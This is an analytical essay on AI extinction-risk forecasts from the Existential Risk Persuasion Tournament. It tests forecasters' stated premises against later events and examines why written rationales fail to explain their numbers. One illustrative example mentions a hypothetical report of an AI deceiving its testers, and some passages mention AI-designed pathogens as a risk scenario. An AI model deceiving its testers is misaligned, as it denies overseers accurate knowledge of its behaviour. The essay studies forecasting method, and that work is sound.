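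The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy on these questions with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so more accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried.

This weakens the case for using the quality of rationales to settle the dispute about extinction. Even if the composite identified every good short-run forecaster in the XPT, their views on long-run risk would still vary about as much as everyone else's. The evidence isn't conclusive, because 38 questions measure individual skill only roughly, which could hide a real correlation. But so far the short-run results don't show that the better forecasters had the better estimate of AI risk.

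### Premises that events have tested

We can also check the reasons themselves, because some of the XPT's rationales contained factual claims about what would happen to AI in the next few years, especially where teams doubted that developers could keep scaling up their models. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (2023) quotes what teams wrote about the cost of the largest AI experiment.

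**The premise that training costs had levelled off failed almost at once.** Team 337 thought that costs had "been stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", and team 341 expected 2024 to be "similar to now". The superforecasters' median for the cost of the most expensive experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the cost of the largest training run in 2023 at $60 million. At the low end of Epoch's range for yearly growth (34%), the cost would reach about $80 million in 2024, more than twice the superforecasters' median.

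Some forecasters suggested that companies would lose interest in AI, but companies went on to spend far more. Team 336 wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over" and pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Someone on team 340 wondered whether recent spending was "just researchers showing off" and companies would soon "come to their senses". Team 336 also recorded an opposing argument that held up well, which was that rich companies were competing hard to sell AI products.

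**Language models were running out of data.** Team 340 thought a shortage of text might mean that "text-oriented systems are hitting a wall", though the writer was unsure the problem would last. The benchmark and Olympiad results show that it didn't stop progress, and by July 2026 the best language models could forecast about as well as superforecasters. Team 336 predicted more specifically that GPT-4 wouldn't be much larger than Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, so even a claim this specific can be hard to check.

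Events have provided a weaker test of the claim that AGI needs a new paradigm. After 2022, developers changed their training methods as well as building larger models, so someone who expected AGI to require new ideas could say that some of them have arrived. The rationales don't specify how large a change would count as a new paradigm. The stronger claim, that research on language models had reached a dead end, has clearly failed.

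The argument from past failures is also weaker now. Team 336 was right that earlier bold predictions about AGI hadn't come true, but a forecaster who used this record to justify low expectations in 2022 would have been wrong about all four AI questions.

### Premises that remain open

The XPT's claims about control, regulation and safety research are harder to judge. The writer on team 344 who doubted that people would give AI dangerous amounts of control didn't say how much would be dangerous. Since 2022, people have given AI systems more to do and governments have responded in various ways, but both sides could probably say these events fit what they wrote. A rationale that named a particular system or law would have been easier to test.

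Nothing that has happened shows whether an AI could kill nearly everyone, whether an AI able to do so would have a reason to, whether remote communities would survive, or whether an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence within weeks. Humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence either way, because even the experts gave extinction by 2030 only a 0.02% chance, so they were at least 99.98% sure that people would still be here in 2026.

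The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and several are again about timing. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

Correcting the premises about timing might not change the superforecasters' estimates of extinction very much. Hadshar put the XPT forecasts of spending and efficiency into a model by Epoch that estimates when AI will make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. With the superforecasters' figures, the model gave a 38% chance of this by 2050 and 66% by 2100. With Epoch's own figures, it gave 70% and 80%. The correction therefore raises the chance by 2050 much more than the chance by 2100. Since the superforecasters' median for extinction was only 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070, they could concede every failed premise about scaling and stay well below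 the experts' 3%, relying only on reasons that events haven't tested.

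## Finding what a written rationale leaves out

If a superforecaster concedes that AI has progressed faster than expected but still gives nearly the same probability of extinction, they must be relying on something other than the speed of AI progress. Often it doesn't appear in the rationale, though a reader can sometimes work out what kind of thing is missing.

### Starting points and weights

Suppose Priya and Tom read the same report about an AI deceiving its testers. Both think this evidence is three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Priya started at odds of 1 to 999, so she moves to 3 to 999, or 0.3%. Tom started at 1 to 9 and moves to 3 to 9, or 25%. They could write the same paragraph about the deception, even though Tom's forecast is more than 80 times Priya's.

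A rationale can also leave out how much weight the forecaster gave a reason. Two people might both start at odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, and both write that killing everyone is hard. If one halves the odds for this reason and the other divides them by 50, they end at 5.3% and 0.2%.

In the XPT, the highest probability a superforecaster gave for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding those who answered exactly zero. Two forecasters who started from the same estimate would end up that far apart if one had about 23 independent pieces of evidence, each worth a factor of three, that the other lacked or rejected, but few rationales contain more than a handful of reasons.

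A couple of outliers could produce such a ratio, so it helps to leave out the extremes. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted the combined forecasts of superforecasters and experts into yearly risks. The 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th. Over the whole period to 2100, these yearly risks add up to about 37% and one in a million. Moving from one to the other would still take 12 of those threefold pieces of evidence.

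Grilo also found that seven of the 163 forecasters, six of them superforecasters, put the risk at exactly zero. Taken literally, this means no evidence could change their minds, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Grilo supposes they meant an astronomically small number, which seems right.

The AI experts disagreed even more about the near future. Their forecasts of extinction by 2030 ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, according to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Experts across most of that range could have written that AGI probably wouldn't arrive in time, because that rationale fits a probability of one in a thousand as well as one in a billion.

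One of titotal's explanations is that small probabilities have no natural lower limit, so the possible error in a guess about extinction isn't limited as it is for more familiar quantities. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania, for example, knows that it is between ten thousand and a billion.

Data don't necessarily determine the starting point either. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the death tolls follow a regular pattern. titotal extended the pattern to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. If the line describing the pattern bent slightly downward, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times smaller. A forecaster could cite all of these attacks without mentioning the choice of line, which matters more than the data.

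Forecasters can also choose a starting estimate out of modesty. In another of titotal's examples, someone who knows little about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a huge eruption within 50 years, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. Phrases such as "I can't rule it out" may be a sign that a forecaster chose a starting estimate this way.

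A simple test is to replace the forecast with one ten times larger and reread the rationale. If it still makes sense, the reasons don't determine the number. Forecasters could partly fix this by stating their starting odds and how much each reason multiplies them. But someone who already has a number in mind can choose multipliers that lead to it, perhaps without noticing.

### Causes the writer doesn't know or doesn't report

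The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned the stockings' position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

They also describe an unpublished experiment that is closer to forecasting. Sixty students guessed how the average student had behaved in three psychology experiments. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen person had behaved. This moved some guesses strongly towards what that person had done and had no effect on others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time.

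Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements mostly by picking causes that seem plausible. In one study, students read a passage from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted nearly the same effect, so the readers' reports seem to have come from a general theory about literature.

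Forecasters also have theories about what shapes their judgements. A superforecaster who has learned to start from a base rate may sincerely report having done so, even if the forecast came to mind first. Few people would think to mention the order in which they read two articles. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to miss the effects of order and anchoring, because these seem like absurd reasons for a judgement.

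The experiments may make people look worse than they are, since the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The researchers were no better than their subjects, though, at predicting what would have an effect.

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) offer a reason for the mismatch. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and then look for arguments to support it. Karger and colleagues give a similar explanation for the lack of movement in the XPT, where participants could also win prizes for persuasive writing.

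An argument can be good even if it isn't why the writer believes the conclusion. If a forecaster adds a sound point about vaccine production after choosing a number, readers can learn something about pandemics from it, but they can't use it to explain the number. Whether a rationale accurately reports the forecaster's reasons therefore matters more for explaining the forecast than for judging the arguments.

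In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the best-known defence of self-reports, Ericsson and Simon argue that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to if they do so while thinking or immediately afterwards. In one card-sorting study, people's stated reasons matched where they placed the card on all but two of 1,962 trials. Many of Nisbett and Wilson's subjects faced much harder questions. Some had to explain why they had behaved differently from people in another group, whom they could not have observed.

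Even a good report will have gaps. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone's thinking is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". People are especially likely to leave out habitual steps because they no longer attend to them, and an experienced forecaster has many habits. Writing may add to the gaps. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test in which people who wrote their ideas down gave noticeably different answers from people who spoke, apparently because writing led people to evaluate and censor their ideas.

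Newer research suggests that people can report fairly well how much weight they gave each factor in a choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine features. Participants then rated how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't just inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

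These choices were much easier to explain than a forecast of extinction. All nine features were on the screen, and people were expressing preferences they knew well. People may be less reliable when the evidence is weak. In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) showed 30 people a face and a spiral, one on top of the other, and asked them to concentrate on one while a computer inferred their choice from brain signals. The computer then displayed the choice, but in a quarter of trials it was set to show the wrong one. People who accepted the wrong answer were more confident than those who correctly rejected it, especially when the brain signals had been weak.

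The computer was right only about 78% of the time in a separate test, so some of the supposedly false reports may have been true. The task is also very different from forecasting. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a confident explanation is accurate.

The clearest sign of an unreported cause is that a forecaster whose reason has been refuted finds a new one and keeps the same number. The first reason probably wasn't supporting the forecast. Forecasters could keep notes or record themselves while they work, since a rationale written a week later will depend more on which reasons seem plausible. Researchers could also use Morris and colleagues' method by describing 50 imaginary futures that differ in features such as the date of AGI and the strength of regulation, and asking for a forecast in each. They could then compare the weights implied by those forecasts with the weights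 the forecaster reports.

### Borrowed numbers

A written rationale may leave out the influence of another person's estimate. The forecaster may have deferred to that estimate deliberately, out of respect for the person's knowledge, or drifted towards it without noticing, which psychologists call anchoring.

The XPT's question documents mentioned Toby Ord's estimate of 10% and a similar one by Joe Carlsmith. One participant, whose own forecast of AI extinction was 22%, suspected that many others had treated these estimates as the extreme end of respectable opinion and hadn't wanted to go higher. This is one person's guess, and it can't be true of everyone, because Grilo's figures imply that about one forecaster in 20 gave 37% or more.

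A reader of the tournament's report made a related argument about the AI experts. The documents listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and the reader thought this had kept the experts' median close to 5%. Their final median was 3%, but it could have been that close for other reasons. An unusual number of individual forecasts at exactly 5% or 10% might be further evidence of the documents' influence, though people like those round numbers anyway.

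There is better evidence that a question's wording can act as an anchor. FRI asked college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. When it asked the same sample to fill in "1 in X", after giving examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, and adds that asking for a percentage may also push answers above 1%. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't separate the two effects. Few of the people who answered 2% would have mentioned the question's format when explaining their answer.

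Deliberate deference is easier to find, because people sometimes admit it. A biology expert in the XPT said afterwards that they had gone along with everyone else's predictions on AI questions because they had little to contribute. Another participant thought that about an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's argument and put in their own numbers.

Deferring is reasonable, but it can produce a forecast that the written rationale doesn't explain. Suppose Lena's own arguments lead her to 0.5%, and she then gives equal weight to Ord's 10%. Averaging the two in log odds gives 2.3%. If her rationale contains only her own arguments, it supports 0.5%, less than a quarter of the forecast she published. A reader might notice that the number looks too high for the text, or that it matches a famous estimate.

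The borrowed figure may also be less reliable than it looks. Ord asked readers to use his numbers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes this caveat but warns that people could still anchor on the numbers too strongly. titotal describes how one prominent person's rough guess could become a community's moderate position, as each newcomer defers to those before. Ten rationales that end at 5% would then all repeat one person's judgement.

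Forecasters can guard against this by writing down a forecast before seeing anyone else's, then a second one afterwards, naming the people who led them to change it. The XPT's private first stage partly did this by hiding teammates' forecasts, but the documents still contained published forecasts. A future tournament could randomly leave earlier estimates out of half the documents and measure the difference in forecasts.

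### Silent members and smoothed-over minorities

Another problem with team rationales is that some members whose forecasts count never contribute to them. One XPT participant recalled that only about a third of their team had joined the discussion. In a team of 12, that would leave eight silent members. If silence were unrelated to members' opinions, there would be a 42% chance that the two middle forecasts, which set the median, both came from silent members. Someone else would then have had to argue for the team's median.

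Some forecasts may have had no real reasons behind them. A participant remembered teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and one who predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. The participant hoped FRI had removed such answers but didn't know whether it had. A reader who looks for an argument behind every forecast will invent explanations for careless ones.

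Dropouts can bias a written rationale in either direction. One dropout was sceptical of the whole subject and had tired of rewording the same general doubt for each question. If many sceptics left for this reason, later rationales would make their case look weaker than it was, while the loss of worried experts who felt nobody was listening would make the rationales too reassuring.

A team's rationale could also omit the unusual opinions of forecasters who stayed. FRI asked teams for the higher and lower cases they found plausible, so an argument that most of the team thought absurd had no obvious place. One participant recalled a teammate who said humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. That belief would fully explain a forecast of zero, but a team might well leave it out.

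A reader can look for missing views by comparing the range of a team's forecasts with the range of its arguments. If the forecasts run from zero to 40% but the rationale only includes arguments for values between 0.1% and 5%, nobody has explained the extremes. Organisers could publish how many members contributed to each rationale, along with one anonymous sentence from every member giving their main reason. They could also ask members who drop out for a final forecast and an explanation, though many won't reply.

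### Shared, private and dangerous reasons

People seldom argue for what they already agree on, so a debate is unlikely to expose a mistake that both sides share. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts, who had argued about AI for months, had both thought all four of the resolved AI results unlikely. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress in some areas.

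Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people often base judgements on the absence of an event but rarely mention it, because absences don't stand out in memory. For example, a forecaster may feel calm about AI largely because no AI disaster has yet killed millions of people, but write a rationale that discusses robotics instead.

Readers can look for a shared assumption by checking what the arguments for high and low forecasts both depend on. An outsider is more likely to notice it, so organisers could ask someone from another field to read the finished rationale and list its unstated assumptions. This won't reveal assumptions that the outsider shares.

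A rationale may also omit private information. An employee of an AI company, for example, may raise or lower a forecast because of unpublished test results but be unable to describe them. The rationale then contains only public facts, which may support the opposite change. The writer can at least state how much the private information changed the forecast, such as by doubling the odds, and whether other forecasters are likely to have it. Readers can't check these statements, though, and a forecaster could make false ones to sound important.

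FRI kept written reasons about extinction from pathogens out of the record to avoid spreading dangerous information. The same caution also seems to have affected the main tournament. The biology expert who deferred on AI thought biological catastrophes were more likely than the superforecasters did, because synthetic biology was making new ways of killing people possible. The expert couldn't convince them, and partly blamed the restrictions on what participants could discuss.

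These restrictions may have weakened the case for AI risk too, since many of the scenarios involved an AI designing a pathogen. A sceptic could safely write that this would take a lot of laboratory work, but someone who knew of a shortcut could not safely describe it in reply. This secrecy probably removes more arguments for high forecasts than for low ones, so the public texts may look more reassuring than the full set of reasons would. But nobody outside could test the missing arguments, so they may have been weak.

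A small group of trusted reviewers could read the dangerous material in private and publish only their forecasts from before and after reading it. Readers would then know how much the hidden reasons changed the reviewers' forecasts, but not whether the change was justified.

### A rationale rewritten

Imagine that Dana gives a 0.5% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and writes:

> AI is improving quickly, and nobody knows how to control systems much smarter than people. But killing everyone would be extremely hard, and governments would step in after the first serious accident.

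The same text would suit a forecast of 0.01% or 5%. A fuller version might look like this:

| Step | Effect on the odds | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 2% | A feeling about technologies that their own developers call dangerous |
| AI is improving quickly | × 2 | 3.9% | The XPT's resolved AI questions |
| Nobody can control much smarter systems | × 1.5 | 5.8% | Published research, and a friend at an AI company who couldn't give details |
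| Killing everyone is hard | ÷ 10 | 0.6% | Dana's own reasoning, leaving out pathogens on purpose |
| Governments would step in | ÷ 2 | 0.3% | The history of aviation and nuclear power, from memory |
| The XPT's AI experts gave 3% | A quarter of the weight | 0.5% | Deference to their knowledge of AI |

Dana adds what would change the forecast:

> If the United States, China and the European Union agree by 2030 to inspect the largest AI projects, I'll divide by four instead of two for government action, and go down to 0.3%. If they don't, I'll stop counting on governments and go up to 0.9%.

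A reader can now find mistakes that weren't visible in the first version. The two later forecasts average to 0.5% only if Dana gives the agreement about a 63% chance. If Dana thinks the chance is 20%, the average is about 0.8%, so either today's forecast or one of the planned changes is wrong. The experts' 3% also probably reflects worries about progress and control that Dana has already counted.

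Other gaps remain. Dana may have adjusted the factors until they produced 0.5%, and can't tell whether seeing the experts' 3% influenced the choice to start at 2%. Nobody can check the friend's information or the omitted reasoning about pathogens, and the table can't include an assumption that Dana has never thought to question. No evidence supports the starting point, so a reader who prefers to start at 0.2% can accept every other line and end at about 0.1%.
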